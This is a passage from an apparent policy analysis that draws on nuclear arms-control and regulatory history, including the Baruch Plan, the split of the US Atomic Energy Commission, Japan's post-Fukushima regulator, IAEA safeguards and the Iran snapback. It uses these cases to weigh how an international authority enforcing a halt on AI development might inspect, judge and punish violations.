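Acheson's side had the better argument about enforcement. If the Soviet Union had seized a plant and refused to give it back, the only effective punishment would have been war, and a vote of the Council would not have made that war much easier to win. The Americans also did not need the vote to fight. One of their memoranda noted that the Charter already allowed self-defence against armed attack, and suggested that the treaty might define "armed attack" to include some preparations for one. MIRI's Protective Actions rest on a similar extension of self-defence. Removing the veto would mainly have given an American-led war the Council's approval. That approval could have helped persuade other countries to help, but the Soviet Union had reason to fear it.

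The proposal was also awkward for the United States. It had insisted on its own veto when the Charter was drafted a year earlier, because the administration would not let others order American troops into action. Time reported that many delegates privately criticised the veto clause as "unrealistic".

### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June by proposing the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months. Only the United States had any at the time. Each state would pass laws to punish violators. One committee would arrange the exchange of scientific information, and another would study how to make sure states complied.

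Each side wanted the other to go first. The Americans offered to stop making bombs once international control was working, but they never specified which conditions would satisfy them, and in July they tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll. The Soviets wanted the bombs gone before control began, and conceded that nothing would guarantee that a second agreement, on inspection, would follow. Their plan could have left the United States with no bombs and no way to find out whether the Soviet Union was making any. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union might have opened its mines and plants to foreigners and then waited indefinitely for the United States to give up its bombs.

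Gromyko defended the veto as a basic principle of the UN, and he objected just as strongly to the Authority itself. He called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and predicted that the control body would interfere in matters that belonged to each state. The Soviet Union had just survived a devastating invasion, and its government also worried that foreign managers and inspectors might discover which parts of the country were weak.

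The voting rules made these problems worse. According to the Russian account, Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), the Authority would have decided by majority, and the majority "clearly belonged to the United States". The source is partisan, but the claim is reasonable, and Wu, writing for Congress, also says that the Soviet Union knew it had little support in UN votes. A Soviet official reading the American plan would have seen a body with managers inside his country, a voting majority he could not block, and a list of offences that might justify war.

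Soviet policy shifted a little. Documents from Stalin's files, which the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that one of the Soviet delegation's scientific advisers complained in October that the delegation seemed to oppose all verification. In November Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov proposed permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved. Inspectors would have reported their findings but left decisions on punishment to the Council, where the Soviet Union would have kept its veto. Nuclear inspectors later worked under a similar arrangement.

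### The vote

On 30 December 1946, the commission voted 10-0 in favor of a report based largely on the American proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*).

The result suggests that Soviet fears of being outvoted were realistic. The commission consisted of the Security Council's eleven members and Canada, so nine of the ten supporters also sat on the Council. Without the veto, seven votes would have been enough for a Council decision. Some of the nine might have hesitated to vote for a war, but the United States could have lost two of them and still had enough votes.

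The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and in March 1947 the Council sent the question back to the commission. A second report followed that September. In May 1948 the commission admitted it had reached a stalemate, and the talks stopped in November 1949, two months after the world learned that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

### Whether another design could have succeeded

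Historians disagree about whether the veto clause prevented an agreement. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who had worked on the early negotiations at the State Department, thought it let the Soviets reject the plan "for the wrong reason", by defending the UN Charter and avoiding a discussion of inspection, where their position was weaker. He also described a missed opportunity in 1947, when a Soviet amendment would have let the control body take some decisions by majority vote. Nobody on the American side found out which decisions the Soviets meant. Wu blames Baruch's inflexibility for this, but by her own account he had resigned after the December vote, so his successors must be at least partly at fault.

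Joseph Lieberman, in his history of the negotiations, suggested a bargain in which the United States recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence and the Soviet Union accepted some foreign inspectors. Wu replies that nobody can prove or disprove this.

Others doubt that any design would have worked. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Holloway warns in an article for the Wilson Center that the attention Stalin and Molotov gave to the negotiations does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Memories that old are weak evidence, but the crash programme is stronger evidence that Stalin was determined to have a bomb.

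The Americans may not have been ready to disarm either. Bechhoefer noted that by January 1947 they had sent so many soldiers home that Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the United States "naked". Wu concludes that both sides would have had to concede more than states had traditionally been willing to.

The pessimists seem to have the stronger case. Removing the veto clause would have left international ownership in place, and Gromyko rejected that too. Dropping ownership as well would have left the kind of inspection system that the consultants thought could not work, and the United States still wanted to keep the bomb and the Soviet Union to acquire it. A more flexible American delegation might still have learned what Stalin would accept, and might have secured some limited inspection, but probably not a world without atomic weapons.

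The Soviet Union expected to be outvoted in the authority, but it also expected to have a bomb within a few years if it stayed out. The case therefore cannot show that majority rule alone will make a treaty fail. A country that depended on imported chips would have less to gain from refusing a halt on AI.

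## Nuclear regulators that promoted what they policed: the United States and Japan

Nobody ever set up the Atomic Development Authority, but the United States and Japan each later made one government body responsible for both promoting nuclear power and policing its safety. Both countries eventually separated the two roles.

The American agency was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a five-member body that had managed a government monopoly on atomic energy since 1946. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies. It required the AEC to continue making weapons, encourage a commercial industry and protect the public from that industry's hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that these jobs were incompatible within one agency. They were staff historians at the agency that took over the AEC's regulatory work, so they had some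 reason to criticize the old arrangement, but they also defend the AEC on several points.

### A permit before the evidence

In the 1950s the AEC had hardly any companies to regulate and badly wanted more. Democrats on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, kept threatening to make the agency build nuclear plants itself if private firms were slow to do so. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

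In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it consumes, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that it did not have enough information to say the reactor would be safe there. While the application was under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to the Joint Committee only if the committee kept it confidential.

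That August the commissioners voted three to one to approve the permit. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily approve one before an applicant had met reasonable safety requirements, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The company still had to resolve the experts' doubts before it could operate the reactor, and the commissioners seem to have believed that it would resolve them.

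Walker and Wellock think that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) valued safety as much as growth but found growth more urgent, because a new reactor was a visible success and a safety question was a matter of judgement. Congress had instructed the AEC to promote nuclear power, and nobody had bribed its officials to do so. This differs from the usual account of regulatory capture, in which an outside interest gets control of a regulator.

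The Joint Committee's staff considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because they thought few qualified people would want to work for a body that only regulated. The consultants of 1946 had said much the same about inspectors. Congress instead passed a law in 1957 that gave the expert panel statutory status, made its reports on licences public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three measures but accepted them because Senator Clinton Anderson had attached them to an insurance bill it wanted for the industry.

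### The dispute over emergency core cooling

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the material in its core is still decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency systems have to flood the core before the fuel melts. Engineers expected the containment building around an older, smaller reactor to hold even melted fuel. By 1967 utilities were ordering much larger reactors, and an AEC task force concluded that year that containment might fail if the emergency cooling did. Public safety therefore depended on emergency cooling systems that hardly anyone had tested.

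The AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho for this purpose since the early 1960s, but it diverted money from that project and other safety research to the fast breeder, despite complaints from its own regulatory staff. Preliminary experiments in late 1970 and early 1971 used an electrically heated model core nine inches long; a real core was twelve feet long. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break that had drained the model.

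The experiments cast doubt on the calculations engineers had used to predict that real systems would work, but they did not show that those systems would fail, because the model differed from a power reactor in many ways. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and withheld information from the Joint Committee, which the law required it to keep fully informed. At the time, the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor, and utilities were complaining about slow licensing. In June 1971, before its task force on the problem had finished, the AEC published interim safety criteria and said it was confident in them.

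News of the experiments got out anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called the criteria vague, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts. Public hearings began in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. They produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript and exposed disagreements among the AEC's experts. The final rule made small but important changes to the criteria.

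The concealment is better evidence against the AEC than the cooling problem. When a real core lost its coolant at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the emergency cooling started as designed, and the core was damaged because the operators turned it down. The AEC's regulatory staff also imposed requirements that the industry opposed, and the interim criteria forced some plants to run at lower power. But a regulator without a breeder programme to protect would have had much less reason to hide a failed test.

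The AEC's job of promoting nuclear power also affected which powers it wanted. When members of Congress proposed letting it regulate the hot water that nuclear plants released into rivers, the AEC opposed the bills unless coal plants had to meet the same conditions, because cooling equipment would have made nuclear power less competitive.

### What the split of 1974 achieved

Nixon's next chairman, James Schlesinger, first tried to change the AEC without breaking it up. In October 1971 he told industry executives that the agency should act as a referee and that they should not expect it to fight their political battles. This pleased some environmentalists, but the disputes continued. Part of the trouble was understaffing, which neither a new chairman nor a new structure would fix. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff had grown by about 50% while its caseload had grown by about 600%.

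President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the act split the AEC into a research administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which both opened in January 1975. Critics of nuclear power wanted the split, and so did supporters of nuclear power, according to the NRC's *Our History*. Nixon had asked for a new agency after the Arab oil embargo, partly because he hoped it would license plants faster.

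The NRC had the final say on safety, so commissioners responsible for building up the industry could no longer overrule the regulatory staff. But it inherited the AEC's regulatory functions and many of its habits. In the NRC's fifth year, half the core melted at Three Mile Island, the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude still influenced the NRC's work. The NRC then expanded its resident inspector programme to put at least two inspectors at every site.

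A later case looks more like ordinary regulatory capture. In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order requiring the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that its owner could check the reactor vessel for cracks. The owner objected, and the staff let the plant run until February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company money. The NRC had not had a promotional mandate for almost 28 years by then, but a regulator that works closely with one industry can still come to treat that industry's costs as its own concern.

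The inspector general's report also counts in favour of the new arrangement, because the AEC had no comparable office in 1971 to publish such a finding about the agency.

### The NRC since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which *How Trump's Nuclear EO Has Transformed The NRC* (Clark, 2026) calls the most sweeping reform of the agency in a generation. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the order directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. Encouraging nuclear power had been one of the AEC's jobs. The following month Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause.

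The order gives the NRC eighteen months to decide on a new reactor and twelve to decide on a licence renewal. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) reports that limits on fee recovery enforce these deadlines. The NRC may still refuse a licence, but it can lose income if its staff need another six months to resolve a doubt. In February 2026, the NRC also announced that it would merge its licensing and inspection teams to create "a single point of accountability". The managers who approved a design would then also oversee the inspectors who look for faults in it.

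*Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) describes an internal document that proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40%. Officials told Nilsen that the resident inspectors would stay. An employee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said that federal inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, warned that political influence on a nuclear regulator puts the whole country at risk.

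Supporters think the agency had become too slow and expensive. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the committee that oversees the NRC, praised its new mission of "enabling" the safe use of nuclear energy (EIN Presswire, *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget*, 2026). She said the NRC had recently renewed one reactor's licence in nearly half the usual time and cost. Much of this began with the ADVANCE Act, which both parties supported in 2024, so not every faster decision should be treated as presidential interference. Ho Nieh, the chairman since January 2026, also defends the agency's autonomy (Acharya, *Independence does not mean isolation*, 2026), though he too wants quicker licensing.

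Others in the government are less comfortable. At the same hearing, Commissioner Bradley Crowell said the NRC could meet its deadlines because it was mostly reviewing one application at a time, and that it might lack the skills to assess new designs (EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*). According to a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), 47 regulations were under revision at once. The letter asked whether anyone had assessed their combined effect on safety and independent oversight, and requested the formal objections that NRC staff had filed.

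No accident has followed from this, and it may be years before anyone can tell whether safety has suffered. The effect on independence is easier to see. At the end of June 2026 the Supreme Court gave the president new power over independent agencies, and critics say he could use it against the NRC (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*). Congress had put promotion and regulation in different agencies, but the same president appoints the heads of both. When his policy changed, the regulator resisted him less than its designers in 1974 probably hoped.

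### Japan before Fukushima

Japan kept promotion and regulation together for much longer. From 2001 its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between NISA and the rest of the ministry. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, sat outside the ministry and was supposed to check NISA's work.

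One early case bears directly on a halt that relies on informants. In 2000 an engineer who had inspected the Fukushima Daiichi plant told the Japanese authorities that its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had concealed cracks in a reactor component. Onishi and Belson reported in the *New York Times* article *Culture of Complicity Tied to Stricken Nuclear Plant* (2011) that regulators gave his name to TEPCO and told the company to inspect its own reactors. The wider falsification of records did not become public until 2002.

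On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. The Diet, Japan's parliament, set up an independent commission under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. The commission held more than 900 hours of hearings and interviewed 1,167 people. In its July 2012 report, it called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO.

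The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could knock out all its electricity. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this but gave it no specific instructions. TEPCO had also put off earthquake reinforcements until 2016, and NISA left the timing to the company. When the earthquake came, TEPCO had made none of the required reinforcements to the three reactors that melted.

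In the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission decided that plants need not prepare for a long loss of all power, and then asked the power companies to write the justification. The Commission was outside the ministry that housed NISA, so NISA's place within the ministry cannot explain everything that went wrong. Both regulators were subject to the same influence from the power companies, which knew more about their plants than either regulator did and lobbied both through the same industry federation.

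### The new authority

In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the Diet's consent. Its founding law restricts staff from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power, so they have less reason to please a future employer. Most of its first employees nevertheless came from NISA.

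The International Atomic Energy Agency reviewed the new authority in 2016 and praised its independence and transparency, but said that its inspectors needed more skill and freer access to plants. The praise deserves some caution because a similar review in 2007 had also judged NISA effectively independent. The authority's decisions are better evidence of its independence. In November 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was the first such refusal under the new rules, and NISA seems unlikely to have made a similar decision against a power company.

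There is also evidence of influence from the nuclear industry and the economy ministry. In 2013 the authority removed a senior official who had given Tsuruga's owner a draft report on those faults before publication. In 2014 the government appointed a commissioner who had received money from the industry. Documents that campaigners released in 2022 showed that the authority's staff had talked to the economy ministry about longer operating lives for reactors before the commissioners publicly took up the question. The commissioners approved the change four to one in February 2023. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, said that it rested on no new scientific finding and would not make reactors safer. Parliament then moved the limit on operating lives into a law that the economy ministry administers. That ministry, which promotes nuclear power, now decides how long reactors may run,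 though the authority still checks the safety of ageing ones.

### What a halt authority with a laboratory would inherit

The reforms in both countries removed the regulator's competing aim of promoting nuclear power but left investigation and judgement in the same body. The NRC and the Japanese authority can each write rules, inspect plants, decide whether an operator has complied and order it to stop, subject to the courts. Within nuclear safety, both are close to what this comparison calls a single authority. Japan formed its authority by merging two regulators.

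The two remedies deal with different failures. A tribunal to judge the AEC's findings would not have helped in early 1971, because the AEC would not have sent it the cooling experiments. An inspectorate with no laboratory and no industry to promote could still mistake a hospital group's computing centre for an illegal training site and then uphold its own mistake. Functional separation addresses that kind of error but does little when an agency withholds evidence.

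Several proposals for a halt would create an international AI laboratory, and some, including MSADS, would put it in the organisation that enforces the halt. Suppose that such a laboratory is about to train a system that member states expect to produce new medicines, and a small experiment suggests that the method for controlling the system may fail. As in 1971, the experiment is too crude to settle the question. The director can publish the result and delay the run, or order more studies and carry on. Member states are impatient, and a delay would embarrass an organisation that is telling everyone else to stop. The director might honestly believe that the problem will be solved in time, as the AEC's commissioners believed of the reactor near Detroit.

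This organisation would face even less outside pressure than the AEC did. Utilities and university scientists could study reactors themselves, whereas a halt would forbid outsiders to do comparable AI research. The organisation would also set the limits that everyone else had to obey, so it could tighten them while exempting its own work.

Moving the laboratory into a separate institution would remove much of this conflict, but its regulator would still need people who understood the technology. The 1974 law gave the NRC its own research office for that reason. A halt regulator could have one too, with the right to see every failed experiment and publish what it learned, unless the details would help someone build a dangerous system. But if the same few governments funded the laboratory and chose its regulator, they could turn the regulator back into a promoter whenever they became impatient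 for results.

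## Nuclear safeguards: the IAEA inspects, the Security Council enforces

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, both promotes nuclear power and checks that states do not use it to make bombs. The American Atomic Energy Commission had a similar pair of jobs but, unlike the IAEA, could also shut down a plant. If the IAEA catches a state cheating, it can withdraw its own help, but anything harsher is up to the UN Security Council, which has different members and voting rules.

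Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept checks, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material. The treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their weapons. These five are also the permanent members of the Security Council, and each can veto its decisions. So nobody has ever had to use this system against a country with a veto, but a halt on AI would have to restrain at least two such countries.

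### Who can stop a case

Under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. If the Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it must tell the state to remedy the breach and report the matter to the Security Council, the UN General Assembly and all the agency's members. The Council can then impose sanctions or authorise force, but it does not have to act.

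Findlay (2015) explains in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* that, in practice, people use their own judgement at every step of reporting. Inspectors take a suspicion to the head of the safeguards department, who decides whether it is credible enough for the Director General. The Director General may then try to settle it privately with the government concerned, which spares everyone embarrassment if the breach was an honest mistake. Since 2003 the staff have not felt bound to use the word "non-compliance" in their reports; they present the facts and let the Board decide whether there was a breach.

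The agency can therefore drop a suspicion without publicity. The Board also appoints and has authority over the Director General, so the monitors depend on the adjudicators more than Madison thought one branch of government should depend on another. However, the Statute forbids the staff to take instructions from any government.

No country has a veto on the Board. Most decisions need a majority of those voting, and abstentions do not count. The quorum is two thirds, so twelve absent members could block a vote, whereas six could under MIRI's September draft. But members prefer consensus and are reluctant to refer a fellow member to the Security Council, so delay is a greater risk than a failed vote. A Security Council decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto.

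The standard of proof is one of the better ideas in the system. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) explains that the officials who negotiated the model agreement around 1970 did not expect inspectors to find a bomb, so they let the Board act whenever the agency cannot confirm that a state has kept its nuclear material out of weapons. A state that refuses to cooperate can therefore be in violation regardless of what it is hiding. But Carlson thinks that the Board needs enough evidence to make diversion more likely than not, and it must give the state a chance to explain. If the same standard applied to the warehouse with two thousand chips, the adjudicators would have grounds to rule against the host state if guards kept inspectors out of one hall, even if nobody knew what was inside.

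The standard also leaves room for favouritism. South Korea (in 2004) and Egypt (between 2005 and 2008) had both failed to declare nuclear material or activities. The Board considered the breaches very serious but did not find either country in non-compliance. Carlson attributes the failures to problems such as poor training and weak regulators, and the Board may well have been right to accept that explanation. But its members have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether South Korea avoided the finding because of its explanation or its political allies. Findlay argues against a fixed definition because the hard cases are ambiguous and states would argue about the wording.

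### North Korea: ten months to a verdict, thirteen years to sanctions

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992, almost five years late. Inspections began that May. When the IAEA analysed North Korea's plutonium, the results suggested that the government had made more than it had declared. The first discrepancy was 60 grams, less than the 100 grams that the agency normally treated as significant, and the staff debated whether to tell the Director General, Hans Blix, before doing so.

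Blix asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 Board members looked at American satellite photographs of one site, the first time the agency had shared a state's intelligence with them. The North Korean ambassador called the pictures fake. The Board demanded access, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against and 4 abstentions.

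The IAEA reached its verdict just over ten months after the first inspection, which is quick for a case against a secretive government. The case then went to the Security Council, which in May "called upon" North Korea to comply. Chinese opposition kept the Council from demanding compliance or threatening sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty in June but still kept the inspectors from doing most of their work.

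In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that prevented the IAEA from working out how much plutonium the reactor had made. The agency's Board then used the main penalty in its own power by cutting off all technical assistance except medical aid. Three days later North Korea resigned from the agency.

The United States dealt with the crisis outside the Security Council. In October 1994 it signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant in return for fuel oil and the promise of two modern reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. They also held seventeen rounds of talks with North Korea about the missing plutonium but made no progress on the main questions, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). The deal collapsed after American officials said in October 2002 that North Korea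 had admitted to a secret uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and left the NPT in January 2003.

The Board reported the case to the Council again that February, but the Council could not agree on what to do. On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested a bomb. Five days later the Council voted unanimously to impose sanctions, thirteen and a half years after the Board's original finding.

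No single veto explains the delay. China did not veto the 1993 resolution, although the possibility of a veto probably helped to weaken it. For much of the time the United States preferred a bargain to sanctions, and the bargain held back North Korea's plutonium production for longer than anything the Council did. But separating inspection from enforcement gave every government that wanted to wait an easy way to do so.

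A permanent member of the Security Council can end a measure that needs renewal by vetoing its extension. A panel of experts used to investigate and report on breaches of the North Korean sanctions, and the Council had to extend its mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the extension, and the panel closed a month later. The sanctions themselves have no end date, so they remain in force despite the veto.

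### Iran: the first case

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed two nuclear sites that Iran had kept secret. The IAEA soon confirmed that Iran had hidden other work. Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend uranium enrichment while they negotiated, and the Board delayed action to give the talks a chance. After Iran resumed part of the suspended work in August 2005, the Board found Iran in non-compliance but waited over four months before reporting the case to the Council.

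Carlson argues that the rules do not allow that choice, because the Board must report non-compliance once it has found it. But the Statute sets no deadline, and members have treated the report as a separate step to hold in reserve while diplomacy continues.

| Step | North Korea | Iran, first case | Iran, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board finds non-compliance | 1 April 1993 (28 for, 2 against, 4 abstaining) | 24 September 2005 (22–1–12) | 12 June 2025 (19–3–11) |
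| Case goes to the Council | 6 April 1993, after 5 days | Vote on 4 February 2006 (27–3–5), after 19 weeks | Vote on 9 September 2026 (23–3–8), after almost 15 months |
| Council's first demand or appeal | 11 May 1993 (13–0–2) | 31 July 2006 (14–1–0) | None needed for snapback |
| UN sanctions | 14 October 2006 (15–0), 13½ years after the finding | 23 December 2006 (15–0), 15 months after the finding | Restored by snapback in September 2025, 3½ months after the finding |

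The Council tightened the sanctions on Iran several times, but it was no longer unanimous by June 2010, when two members voted against new sanctions and one abstained. Meanwhile, Iran increased its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a few hundred to about 19,000 in 2013. The sanctions did not stop the programme, though they probably helped bring about Iran's July 2015 deal with six powers and the European Union.

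### The snapback: a veto that restores sanctions

The 2015 deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), lifted the UN sanctions in exchange for strict limits on enrichment. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back. The negotiators solved this in Resolution 2231, which the Council passed unanimously, by changing the question on which it would vote:

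1. A state that is part of the deal notifies the Council that it believes Iran has seriously failed to keep its commitments.
2. This starts a period of thirty days. Any Council member may propose a resolution to *continue* the relief from sanctions, and if nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes. The resolution needs at least nine votes and no veto, as RFE/RL (2025) reported.
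4. If it fails, the old sanctions return automatically at the end of the thirty days.

Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions on Iran back could veto the resolution to continue the relief, so the veto could only hurt Iran, although it normally protects the accused state. Russia and China could not use their votes to keep the relief in place if another permanent member opposed it.

The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. Nearly all the other Council members replied that a state outside the deal could not trigger the procedure, and the Council's president declined to take the matter further.

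Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, sent their own notice on 28 August 2025. South Korea, which held the Council presidency in September, put forward the required resolution. On 19 September only China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria supported it, according to PBS News' *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran 'snapback' sanctions* (2025) and other reports. A week later the Council voted nine to four, with two abstentions, against a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by six months (Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025)). The sanctions returned the following night.

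The resolution to keep the sanctions relief fell five votes short, so nobody needed to veto it. The outcome still depended on the vote being about whether to keep the relief. If the Europeans had needed to pass new sanctions, Russia or China could have vetoed them.

Russia and China say the snapback never legally happened. According to Security Council Report (2025), they argue that the three governments had lost the right to use Resolution 2231 by breaking their own promises under the deal and reimposing national sanctions. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) added that the Europeans had skipped a 35-day dispute procedure. The Europeans answer that they started that procedure in January 2020 and that it settled nothing. Their case looks better than the American one in 2020 because they were still in the deal, though no court has ruled on it.

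The procedure therefore still depended on someone, in effect the Council's president, to judge whether a notice was valid. The presidency changes every month, and Russia was due to take it on 1 October 2025. If a notice had been sent a few weeks later, Russia might have used the presidency to refuse to call the vote.

An automatic rule also cannot make states enforce the sanctions it restores. A statement published by Iran Watch calls the European notice "null and void" and denies that it creates any obligations for other UN members. China's refusal to recognise the sanctions weakens them considerably because China is the main buyer of Iran's oil.

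The designers of a halt could still copy the snapback. A complaint against a state would start a thirty-day clock, after which its supply of AI chips would end unless the deciding body voted to continue it. This would suit a slow violation, such as building up a hidden stock of chips, but a training run on two thousand chips would be over in six days. It would also give the accuser much power. The snapback did not require the IAEA to find a violation, only one state in the deal to believe there was one. A similar rule for chips could let the United States cut off a Brazilian university by complaining and then vetoing the renewal.

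Pierre Goldschmidt, a former deputy head of the IAEA, proposed a safer approach in which the Council would pass a general resolution in advance, applying to any state the IAEA found in non-compliance (Goldschmidt 2008). The Board's finding would then have consequences without another Council vote, and no single accuser could trigger them. Governments would also have to agree on the rule before they knew whether the next case would involve a friend or an enemy. The Council has not adopted the proposal, presumably because its permanent members prefer to decide case by case.

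### Attacks by individual states

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time, because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several sites. Only 19 of the 35 members voted in favour, according to MyJoyOnline. The Board put off deciding when to report the case to the Council. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, both without asking the Council for permission.

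Until then the IAEA had inspectors in Iran. It estimated that on 13 June Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to the 90% that a bomb needs. By the agency's usual measure, that would be enough, if enriched further, for about ten bombs. Iran had just declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the attack began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

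The inspectors left Iran by the end of June 2025. They later returned to some undamaged facilities (TRT World's *UN nuclear inspectors return to Iran as watchdog urges deeper cooperation*). On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again and struck more nuclear sites. In September inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant but could not get into any other facility (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran has told the agency that inspections cannot resume until the American military threat ends, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

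The Board finally reported Iran to the Council on 9 September 2026, its first such report on Iran in twenty years (Gauquelin and Zappei (2026), in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). Russia, China and Niger voted against (Al-Monitor, 2026). By then the UN sanctions were back, at least in the view of the governments that had restored them, and the United States, one of the resolution's four sponsors, was at war with Iran. That made Iran's refusal easier to defend. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported the objection that inspections were impossible while the war continued. This is reasonable for bombed sites, but less convincing as a reason to withhold records or access to undamaged sites.

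Supporters of the attacks can point out that the IAEA and the Security Council had dealt with Iran for more than twenty years without ending its enrichment, while the bombing put its main plants out of action in days. In October 2026 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. That is a real result, but the attacks also ended most of the monitoring. Before June 2025 outsiders knew roughly how much highly enriched uranium Iran had and where it was. About eighteen months later they knew neither, so nobody can check whether Iran has diverted any of it, though it may not have.

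Two earlier attacks give opposite impressions of what happens when states act alone. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert. Almost four years later the Board concluded that it had very likely been an undeclared nuclear reactor, and Syria is not known to have built another. Had Israel waited for the Board, the reactor could have been running for years. In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, partly because they believed it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors, who had returned to Iraq in November, had told the Council that they had found no evidence of this. They had also shown that some documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were fake. The inspectors were right, but the separation between monitoring and enforcement did not stop a state willing to act without a verdict.

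North Korea never suffered such an attack. American officials considered bombing its reactor in 1994 but feared a war that would devastate South Korea. When states act individually, they seem to consider whether the target can hit back more than how serious the violation is. Under a halt, the threat of force would therefore work best against the countries that matter least to AI development.

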